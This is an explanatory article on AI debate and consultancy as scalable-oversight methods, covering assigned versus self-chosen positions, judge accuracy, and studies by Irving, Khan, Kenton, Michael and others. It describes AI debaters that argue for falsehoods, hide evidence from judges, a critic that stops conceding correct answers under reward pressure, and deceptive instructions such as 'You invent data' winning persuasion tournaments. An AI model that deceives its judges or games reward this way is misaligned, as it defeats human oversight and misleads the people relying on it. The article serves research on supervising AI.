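# Assigned and Self-Chosen Positions in AI Debate

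## What is AI debate, and who decides what each side argues?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer or check without help. Two models, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who is a person or, in most experiments, a weaker model. The judge reads the arguments and decides who wins. Researchers use the verdict either to measure whether the arguments make the judge more accurate or to reward the debaters in training. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise systems accurately when they know more than their supervisors.

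In AI debate, researchers can assign each debater an answer to defend, including one they know is wrong, or let the models choose their own. Published experiments called "debate" differ on this, and the difference affects both what the verdict measures and what models would learn from training on it.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method while its authors were at OpenAI, when language models were still too weak to try it. People can train a model by rating its answers if they can tell good answers from bad ones. When a flaw is too subtle for the rater to notice, a second model could point it out. But the criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to it. Debate lets two models continue this exchange until the remaining dispute is one a person can judge. Irving later told Quanta Magazine (*Debate May Help AI Models Converge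 on Truth*) that the idea began as a variant of Christiano's work on breaking complex questions into smaller ones.

In the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making brief statements, and then the judge picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

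The approach depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, Irving and his co-authors hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone), both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which copies of one model play both sides and learn from the result, can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting model will be about as capable as one without the safety training.

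Their prime-counting example shows how one debater can expose the other's lie. The question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but can add and can test whether a given number is prime. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. The judge can check that the two counts add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of the counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again points to a false part, until they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 2ⁿ numbers needs only about n halvings. Alice would lose with a false total against a competent Bob, so her best opening is the true total.

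The general version comes from complexity theory. Suppose a judge H has to decide quickly (in polynomial time). With one model and no opponent, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some argument x that H accepts. If an opponent can reply once, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x survives every possible reply y. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. The theorem assumes that the judge has little time but never errs, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. They also describe how training could go wrong. Both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice,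 then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

In this game the debaters choose their own answers, and the rules explicitly let them give the same one. A section of the paper titled "No one is forced to lie" contrasts this with a courtroom or a debating society, where the sides are fixed. The paper describes two benefits: the designers don't have to specify in advance what fooling a human would consist of, and they don't explicitly train a model to deceive. However, the paper's own image experiment assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and most later experiments also assigned the sides.

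### Who picks, who opposes, who may concede

Most of the variety among debate experiments comes from three choices: who picks the first answer, who picks the answer against it (if there is one), and whether a debater who thinks the opponent is right may admit it. Researchers can make each choice independently of the others.

Concession gets the least attention. Irving and his co-authors hold that a debater who changes answers midway should lose, as when Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, assign each debater a statement and require it to keep to a single coherent line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift into a shared position and express it in different words. Elasky, Nakasako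 and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let one side agree with the other at the outset, but neither side can switch after that.

Allowing a debater to concede also has little effect if it has no reason to do so. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to write solutions and to criticise them. One version of the critic's prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, but the critic earned reward only to the extent that the judge rejected the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

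Six designs cover nearly everything researchers have tried.

| Design | Who picks the first answer | Who picks the opposing answer | Can anyone concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | The experimenter | Nobody; there is no opponent | No |
| Open consultancy | The model | Nobody; there is no opponent | No one to concede to |
| Assigned debate | The experimenter | The experimenter | Usually not |
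| Open debate | One debater, the protagonist | Nobody; the opponent gets whatever is left | Usually not |
| Proposer and critic | The proposer | Nobody; the critic disputes the proposer's solution | In some versions the critic may agree |
| Both sides choose freely | One debater | The other debater | They may agree from the start |

### One question, six ways

Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%, and the judge is unsure whether the final price is the same as the original or lower. It is lower, because 100 becomes 120, and 20% off 120 leaves 96. The tempting wrong answer is "the same".

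In assigned consultancy, the experimenter runs the question twice, telling the model to defend "lower" in one session and "the same" in the other. In the first, the model shows the arithmetic. In the second, it argues that equal percentage increases and decreases cancel out, perhaps knowing that this is wrong. The judge sees the question, both options and one side's case, and can usually question the consultant before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) uses assigned consultancy as its baseline, with a 50% chance that the consultant argues for the correct answer.

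In open consultancy, the model first works out an answer, then defends it. If it gets to 96, the judge hears only the case for "lower". If it makes a mistake, the judge hears only the case for "the same", from a model that hasn't found the right answer. The transcript looks just like one from assigned consultancy, and only the chance that the defended answer is right is different.

In assigned debate, each debater is given an answer to defend, and a judge reads both cases, usually over several rounds. Suppose the question is whether a number that rises 20% and then falls 20% ends up lower or the same. The debater assigned "the same" says the two changes cancel, and the debater assigned "lower" points out that the second 20% comes off a bigger number. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge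 could not see, so the judge had to rely on what they chose to report from it. The researchers also swapped the order of the two answers, since judges can favour an answer because of where it appears on the page. The models did not choose their answers, although Quanta Magazine wrote that each "offered an answer".

In open debate, the protagonist chooses its answer and the opponent must argue for the other one. If the protagonist wrongly picks "the same", for example, the opponent gets the true answer, "lower". *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced the format. Because the judge reads an ordinary two-sided transcript, as in assigned debate, the paper reused its assigned debates instead of running new ones. It labelled as protagonist whichever debater held the answer that the same model gives when asked the question directly.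 In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), the protagonist did choose before the debate began, and the other model then received the opposite stance.

Proposer-critic debate doesn't need a list of possible answers. The proposer writes out a solution (100, 120, 96, therefore lower) and the critic looks for mistakes in it. The judge sees the question, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the solution is right rather than choosing between two answers. If the critic's reward depends on the judge rejecting the solution, it has to object even to a correct one, perhaps by saying that the question never mentions a price of 100. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic can agree with the solution.

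When both models choose their answers freely, they will probably both write "lower", and the judge gets two similar solutions. They might also both write "the same". Elasky and Nakasako, who tested this format in a study posted in February 2026, therefore let the judge rule that both debaters are right or that both are wrong. The 2018 game also lets debaters choose their answers freely, but it always has one winner, so two debaters who agree would have to compete on the quality of their statements about the answer.

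### Measuring with debate and training with it

Most published work is inference-only, meaning that researchers prompt existing models to play the roles and record the verdicts without training the models further. This includes the experiments of Carro and colleagues, with 507 decisions by human judges and more than 75,000 by model judges, and the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the theory predicts accurate supervision only for debaters that have already converged in training against the judge. Inference-only experiments show how arguments from today's models affect a judge, but those models mostly learned to be helpful and honest by other means and have not yet been rewarded for winning debates.

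During training, the judge's verdict determines each side's reward. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both proposer and critic, and a weaker, fixed judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes accept the solution, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training then makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned more. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, instead samples many solutions and critiques from a fixed model and keeps the ones the judge scores most favourably for their side. This imitates some of the pressure of training with much less work, but it can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and carries over to the next.

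Training and measuring call for different yardsticks. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. Answer accuracy is how often the answer a model chooses to give is right, whatever the judge makes of it. Where the judge accepts or rejects one self-chosen answer, a little arithmetic connects them. Let p be how often the model chooses the right answer, a how often the judge accepts a right answer, and b how often the judge rejects a wrong one. Then

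judge accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b

and answer accuracy is simply p.

Suppose a credulous judge accepts 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 30% of wrong ones (b = 0.3). If the experimenter assigns right and wrong answers equally often (p = 0.5), the judge is right 60% of the time. If the model chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9), the same judge is right 84% of the time, though no more discerning. In practice a and b may shift as well, since the questions a model gets wrong tend to be the hard ones. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the model's own choice was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so the effect is not small. A judge who accepted everything would have an accuracy of exactly p but would be useless as a source of reward, because every answer would get the same reward. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1,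 a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight however many there are of each.

Answer accuracy matters most when debate is used for training because, as Irving and colleagues note, the game can stop at test time as soon as the debaters have stated their answers. The user gets the answer, so the useful test of a training run is whether the answers improved. Kenton and colleagues check this in their 2026 experiment by comparing the proposer's final answers with an answer key withheld from both the judge and the training algorithm. An experiment with assigned positions can't measure this accuracy from its debates, since its debaters don't choose their answers.

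## Why do researchers make AI debaters argue for wrong answers?

Researchers who assign positions can't measure answer accuracy, but they get a cleaner measure of the judge. If positions are assigned at random, the judge learns nothing about whether an answer is correct from seeing a model defend it, so only the argument can help.

Assigning wrong answers matters most in consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. In a debate between one right and one wrong answer, each has a defender, so a judge who knows nothing about the question starts at even odds. A lone consultant that picked its own answer would usually be right, and the judge could rely on that without following the argument.

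### What even odds do to the score

When the experimenter sets p to one half, the formula for judge accuracy, p·a + (1 − p)·b, becomes

judge accuracy = (a + b)/2

which is the same as 1/2 + (a − (1 − b))/2. Here a is how often the judge accepts a right answer and 1 − b how often it accepts a wrong one, so a judge beats a coin only if a is the larger. A judge who believes every consultant has a = 1 and b = 0, and scores 50%. So does a judge who believes none of them, and so does one who accepts 70% of answers whatever the argument (a = 0.7, b = 0.3).

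Roger's blog post *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes that consultants pick their own side. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments pointed out that if the model chooses its side and is right 90% of the time, a judge can defer to it completely and get 90% accuracy "while not supervising it at all".

Real supervision can even lower accuracy. A judge who accepts 85% of right answers and rejects 75% of wrong ones scores 80% under random assignment, while a judge who accepts every answer scores 50%. But if the model chooses 1,000 answers and 900 are right, the first judge catches 75 of the 100 mistakes and rejects 135 right answers. That judge scores 84%, while accepting every answer scores 90%. To beat deference, a judge has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, which is hard when wrong answers are rare.

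Even odds also make methods easier to compare. If one method starts from a model that is right 90% of the time and another from one that is right 50% of the time, it is hard to tell from their final accuracies which method helped the judge more. A 90% starting point also leaves only ten points to gain, so a real difference between two methods may be too small to detect.

Researchers also assign wrong answers to collect enough examples of a model defending them. Oversight is meant to catch a model's mistakes, but a model that is right 90% of the time defends a mistake in only about ten of every hundred sessions when it chooses its own position. If judges catch 60% of mistakes, an estimate of that rate from ten sessions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Randomly assigning the model one of two answers gives about fifty such sessions, which reduces the standard error to about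 7 points.

### Standing in for feedback that can't tell right from wrong

The other reason for the coin toss is how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University, introduced assigned consultancy as a "worst-case variant" of this process. In both, one person listens to one expert who may be unreliable. In assigned consultancy, the expert deliberately argues for a falsehood half the time, whereas under RLHF dishonesty might develop unnoticed, for instance as a habit of telling people what they already think.

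The researchers used people to see what a skilled deceiver could do. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on the university's debate team. The debates were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and most readers got the questions wrong after 45 seconds with the text. The judges' opening estimates were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, close to the even odds in the design. A debater could write 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations from the story. A consultant's limits were double, so the judge saw the same amount of text per round in both formats.

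Judges reached 84% accuracy with human debate and 74% with human consultancy. They also gave probabilities, and the scoring rule subtracted a little for each extra round. On average, judges in consultancies scored worse than if they had said "50%" at the start and stopped, while judges in debates scored better than that.

The evidence is weaker than the ten-point gap suggests. It rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the pool of debaters changed during the study. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) assuming all the sessions are independent, which Michael and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true.

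Judges' accuracy in the consultancies depended on which answer the consultant had to defend. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those cases. Since accuracy across all human consultancies averaged 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the true answer. With GPT-4 as the consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the true answer and 87% of the time when it defended the false one, which averages to roughly the 80% reported.

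These rates show how much the results depend on random assignment. When answers were assigned at random, judges did better with GPT-4 (80%) than with the human consultants (74%). If both kinds of consultant had defended the right answer 90% of the time and judges had behaved the same way, judges would have done worse with GPT-4 (about 75%) than with the humans (about 85%). Judges would behave differently once they learned that the consultant was nearly always right, but we still can't use a figure from assigned consultancy to predict how people will do with a model that chooses which answer to defend.

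The judges' mistakes fit the worst-case argument. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and there was no opponent to supply it. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater overlooked evidence that would have helped. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only about 25 mistakes. Michael and his co-authors still predict from them that more skilful experts will hide evidence better, which would hurt consultancy, and overlook less of it, which would help debate.

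### Judges who believe what they are told

The argument for even odds assumes that judges will defer to a mostly reliable model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with people who knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with GPT-3.5 to talk to. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which was still less than the model alone. Half the participants had first read arguments generated for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis these people did better on the questions the model got wrong.

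The second study gave people far more time. Each of 106 freelancers checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also got a list of suggested checks written by GPT-4. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answer than before, including when it was wrong. When they found no evidence against an answer, they tended to treat that as confirmation. One wrote, about a question the model had got wrong, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

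A protocol can look good even when people aren't checking the model's answers. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for its factual questions and found that longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers, and that accuracy was highest when people had not consulted the model at all. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy beats either party alone without any checking, but its benefit shrinks as models come to know everything the person knows.

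Random assignment exposes this sort of credulity, as the consultancy condition in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study shows. The model, Claude Opus 4.5, had to defend one of two statements about an unfamiliar technology, for example on whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Each person chose a statement, went through three short rounds, and chose again. The 80 people who consulted a single model went from 51% right to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Of these people, 22.5% moved from the right statement to the wrong one, and 20% moved the other way. People would behave this way if they found the true and the false case about equally convincing. If the model had usually defended the right statement, the participants would have seemed to be learning.

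Among 92 people who read a debate, 21% moved to the right statement and 4% to the wrong one, which raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. This is good evidence that reading both sides corrected more errors than it caused. The evidence that debate leaves people better off than consultancy is weaker, because the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The two groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight.

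The study's evidence for debate is much weaker when models are the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 answered most questions correctly beforehand, and its accuracy fell under both methods, from 84% to 77% after consultancy and from 85% to 79% after debate. GPT-5.2 improved with debate, from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%, which is about chance level.

Carro and colleagues also instructed some model judges to hold either a true or a false view of the topic in advance. Consultancy moved both groups of Claude Sonnet 4 judges towards the middle: those with the true view fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false view rose from 11% to 21%. The formula predicts this for a judge who is partly persuaded by whatever it reads, since a fully credulous judge ends at 50% wherever it starts. Debate moved both groups further from the middle, from 91% to 93% for the true view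 and from 13% to 8% for the false view. The opposing case seems to have given these judges reasons to keep their initial view.

### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Roger objects in *Open consultancy* that assigned consultancy is roughly a one-round debate with one side deleted at random. A judge who hears only one side will nearly always do worse than one who hears both, so debate is almost certain to beat this baseline, and beating it is weak evidence that debate is the best use of an untrusted model.

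The 2024 results from Kenton and colleagues give some support to the complaint. With models as judges, debate beat randomly assigned consultancy on every type of task they tried, but the results were mixed when they compared debate with a judge answering without help. Debate may therefore have beaten consultancy because consultancy was a weak baseline.

The judge can also weaken the consultancy baseline. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael noted that the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. When the consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer, such a judge can be at most 60% accurate, because even if it accepted every right answer, it would also accept 80% of the wrong ones. A judge that took these odds into account would be much more suspicious of the consultant, and consultancy would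 perform better.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, answered part of this. They trained a better-calibrated judge and added new baselines, including a "double consultancy" in which the judge gets one-sided cases for both answers. Training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not. However, double consultancy was the strongest baseline, which suggests that part of debate's advantage over ordinary consultancy comes from the judge hearing both cases, whether or not the debaters rebut each other.

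The rest of the disagreement is about what the experiment is for. Under Roger's post, the defender of the coin toss said that assigned consultancy was meant to measure how much useful information a judge gets out of a method, not to be a practical way to get answers. Roger accepted it as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work, but held that people asking how best to use an untrusted model should compare debate with the best alternative, such as a consultant that chooses its own answer. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the conference version of the work by Recchia's group, supports Roger's view and recommends that tests of oversight methods consider the self-choosing consultant as a baseline.

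Both positions can be right, but they justify different claims. If debate beats assigned consultancy, that is evidence that an opponent helps the judge, but not that people should use debate. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) raise a related worry, that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose a common benchmark that scores a method by how strongly it rewards telling the truth over deceiving.

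### No deployed model is told to be wrong at random

The form of consultancy is realistic enough. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this position. But the odds differ, because commercial models are right much more than half the time on most of what people ask them, and people know it.

One reply, suggested by the commenter on Roger's post, is that supervisors with limited time would focus on the answers most likely to be wrong rather than check at random. Among those answers, the odds of being right would be closer to even. This seems plausible wherever something flags the doubtful cases, but it doesn't help with confident mistakes that nobody has flagged.

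When a coin toss decides which answer a consultant defends, the judge knows that half of all consultants are arguing for a falsehood and has no reason to trust any of them. The experiment therefore can't show how trust goes wrong. Recchia and colleagues let the model give its own answer for this reason. Their participants deferred to the model because they had good grounds to, and an oversight method has to work for people in that position.

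The term "worst case" also overstates what random assignment measures. Experimenters may make the consultant behave as badly as they can within a dishonest session, but they spread those sessions evenly over the questions, and real errors may be concentrated on some of them. Suppose judges catch 90% of false answers on one half of the questions and 30% on the other. With random assignment, b comes out at 60%, but a model that is wrong only on the second half, by accident or by design, gets past the judge 70% of the time. The experimenter also picks the false answer, which may not be the one that would fool people best. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own study, which used fixed, assigned statements, measures how debate holds up on average and not against the worst claims a model might find.

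### Models that argue badly for falsehoods

Oddly, judges did better when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, which points to another difficulty. Companies train their models to be helpful and honest, and a model told to defend a falsehood may do it half-heartedly. Judges in the New York experiment could apparently recognise an assigned lie by its clumsiness, or get the model to make the case for the other side. When GPT-4 was honest, judges had no such sign to go on, so they always had some doubt. If future models lie better, a b of 87% is far too optimistic, and any advantage for honesty measured with today's models partly reflects their training. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* raises this possibility. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports a similar effect for questions of opinion, where models argued more persuasively for positions they already held.

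To get round this problem, Michael's group used human debaters, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win from either side, and Carro and colleagues relied on their rule that a debater keep to one line of argument. Carro and colleagues' consultancy results suggest that the difficulty has shrunk since GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.5, arguing for the false statement half the time, moved people away from the right answer about as often as towards it. The comparison is loose, since the 2023 judges were practised and could question the consultant for as long as they liked, while the 2026 participants were unfamiliar with the topic and had only three rounds. But people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are more like the 2026 participants.

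## Do debaters argue better for true answers, or for answers they believe?

Debate can help a judge only if true answers are usually easier to defend than false ones. This advantage is hard to see in a single debate, because the winner may have had the better side or may be the better debater. Researchers separate the effect of the side from the debater's skill by making each debater argue both answers to every question.

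Experiments of this kind have mostly found that models win more often when they argue for the true answer. The reason is less clear. True answers may have better evidence behind them, or models may argue half-heartedly for falsehoods, as GPT-4 seemed to do when it was the consultant. The difference matters for training because rewarding a model for winning won't change the evidence, but it could teach the model to defend falsehoods with more conviction.

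### How swapping sides works

Suppose debaters X and Y argue 100 questions before the same judge. X defends the true answers and wins 80 times. They then swap answers and repeat the 100 questions, and X, now defending the false answers, wins 40 times.

X's average win rate is 60%, which is a fair measure of skill because X and Y each defended every answer once. The true answer won 80 times in the first run, when X defended it, and 60 times in the second, when Y did. Its overall win rate of 70% measures the honest advantage. Researchers need an answer key to compute the honest advantage, but not X's average win rate.

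With many debaters, some of whom never meet, researchers summarise the win rates as Elo ratings, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each debater gets a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who wins:

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^((Y's rating − X's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. X's 60% win rate against Y corresponds to a 70-point lead. A computer searches for the ratings that best fit the observed win rates. Only the differences between ratings affect the predicted win rates, so researchers set one debater's rating to zero and measure the others relative to it.

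Researchers express the honest advantage in Elo points by splitting each debater into two players, one that always defends true answers and one that always defends false ones. In the example, X defending the true answer beat Y defending the false one 80% of the time, a gap of 241 points, and Y defending the true answer beat X defending the false one 60% of the time, a gap of 70 points. The two gaps add up to 311 points, which is the sum of X's and Y's honest advantages.

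These two matches can't show how the 311 points divide between X and Y, but a match between X and a copy of itself can. If the judge picks the true answer in 75% of those debates, X's rating is 191 points higher when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. The other 120 points are then Y's, so a judge watching Y debate its own copy should be right about 67% of the time.

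When a model debates its copy, honest advantage and judge accuracy measure the same thing on different scales. The copies are equally skilled, so only the side each one defends can affect who wins. A side may win because the evidence favours it, because the debater puts more effort into it, or because the judge believed it before the debate. A judge who knows the answer and ignores the debate will still produce a very large honest advantage.

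### Khan and colleagues: the advantage grew with skill

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters make a judge more or less accurate. They used reading-comprehension questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset, keeping only those that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of the hurried readers did. Each debater defended either the right answer or the wrong answer that readers had rated most tempting. The judge, who couldn't see the text, read three rounds of argument, with at most 150 words per debater per round. A simple program checked the debaters' quotations against the text and marked each one as verified or unverified.

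The researchers made 20 debaters of different strengths from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. In the best-of-N method, a model writes N versions of an argument and another model, prompted to act as the judge, picks the most persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, a critic suggests improvements and the debater rewrites its argument. Each of the 20 debaters debated four opponents on 291 questions, taking both sides, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

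On a scale where plain Claude 2.1 is zero, GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo using best-of-16 had −60, averaged over three model judges. Given this 201-point gap, GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of their debates when both models argue both sides.

Models had higher ratings when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The same trend appeared when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, though these judges were less accurate and their decisions produced a narrower range of debater ratings.

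The accuracies below are for the strongest debaters and consultants, which used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16.

| What the judge had to go on | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy, with right and wrong answers equally often | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | Not tested |

The 76% for debate is equivalent to an honest advantage of almost 200 Elo points. The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The 60% comes from a separate test with 480 judgements on 24 questions. Debate beat consultancy whether judges could ask questions or only read a transcript.

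In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training with human feedback had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left more room for improvement on the wrong side. But the same should be true of debaters, and among them the side defending the right answer improved more. The most likely explanation is that a debater faces an opponent, who can quote the passage that a dishonest debater leaves out.

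### Why the story setting may flatter honesty

Some of the honest debaters' advantage came from verified quotations. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges were most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when debaters mixed quotations with their own arguments, and least accurate when debaters could not quote. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations. A story presumably contains more passages that support the true answer than the false one, so a debater who gets better at finding passages gains more when arguing for the true answer. Consistent with this, the researchers judged that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly in 67% of the debates where human judges erred.

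That is a reason to expect the advantage to grow where a judge can easily check evidence, but not where there is nothing to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, a dishonest debater could make up an alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out.

Another problem is that the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and rewriting the prompts didn't fix this. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, a model might admit to the error it had just put into its own solution. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because a long story offers material for either side, which makes concessions rarer. If debaters always conceded when defending a false answer, the judge would be 100% accurate and the honest advantage would be very large, but the method would be useless with a model that was willing to lie or didn't know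 the answer. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning debaters for average win rate rather than judge accuracy, because conceding loses debates but raises the judge's accuracy.

They also found that people and models respond to different arguments. Human judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 using best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo using best-of-16, than with the GPT-4-Turbo debater, which supports the main result. But the human judges were almost equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated those debaters 139 points apart.

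### Kenton and colleagues: an advantage for everyone, but little growth

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the split ratings to a wider set of questions. Some were extractive, like those in QuALITY, and drew on a text that only the debaters could see. Others were closed, meaning the judge had the same information as the debaters. These covered mathematics, logic, science and common misconceptions.

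The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to ten players, an honest and a dishonest version of each debater. They divided by 500 in the Elo formula instead of 400, so 100 of their points equal 80 of Khan and colleagues' points. This doesn't change the direction of any result.

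All five debaters had a higher rating when they defended the correct answer. On extractive questions, this advantage seemed to grow slightly as debaters became more persuasive, but there was no clear trend on closed questions. Judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings on extractive questions and hardly changed on closed ones. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini's rating without making the judge significantly more accurate.

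Kenton and colleagues' debates lasted only one turn, in which the two debaters wrote opening statements simultaneously and neither replied to the other. The claim behind debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but these debates included no refutation. The researchers therefore measured the honest advantage only in opening statements, and that advantage might grow with skill only when debaters can attack each other's cases. However, in other experiments they found no significant difference between one turn and three, so extra turns would not necessarily have helped.

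The honest advantage was especially common on the closed questions. Good reasoning may be convincing even without quotations, but the judge may also have already known many of the answers, or debaters may have been conceding, as Khan and colleagues had seen on this kind of question. Kenton and colleagues note that training for honesty may have hampered their dishonest debaters, and suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful.

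A judge's errors can also cancel out an honest debater's advantage. The researchers read 24 full debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw that the judge missed. Improving the debaters' rebuttals may not help if the judge can't follow them.

Neither experiment settles whether the advantage grows with skill. Khan and colleagues used 20 debaters, but these were variants of four models, all tested on one dataset, so the points on their trend line are not independent. Kenton and colleagues used more varied questions but only five debaters. Their judge also seemed to favour models from its own family, since it rated GPT-3.5 lower than that model's general ability would suggest. The safest reading is that skill helps honesty most when the judge depends on the debaters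 for evidence and can check it.

### What later experiments found

Both studies used models from 2023 and early 2024. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, went back to QuALITY with the Qwen 2.5 models and improved the debaters' instructions instead of their arguments. They started with 35 short instructions in seven families, including rational argument, flattery and deception. One deceptive instruction was "You invent data". They tested the instructions against each other in tournaments, and each match covered both answers and both speaking orders. After each tournament, they dropped the worse half and had a model write new versions of the better half. They repeated this for 20 generations.

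Instructions with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89 for the smallest model. This supports Khan and colleagues' main result, though perhaps less strongly than such a high correlation normally would. The correlation comes from a run with only ten questions and includes all seven families, one of which the researchers deliberately bred to be incompetent. Instructions that both lose debates and confuse the judge would raise the correlation.

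In a second set of runs, Reedi and colleagues rewarded pairs of debaters for helping the judge find the right answer. The instructions bred to win often did as well on new questions as those bred for truth, and their accuracy usually fell less from the training questions to the new ones. The biggest difference in this drop was 14 percentage points, but that was with the smallest model and three training questions. With 100 training questions, the difference ranged from 3 points in favour of winning to 1.6 points in favour of truth, depending on the model.

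In an example tournament run with the smallest model, the rational instructions led for most of the 20 generations, but the deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The researchers conclude that persuasion shouldn't be the only objective, because it can reward deception. A judge's accuracy can improve on average while the winning strategies become less honest, so improvement over a short run is weak evidence of what will happen over a long one.

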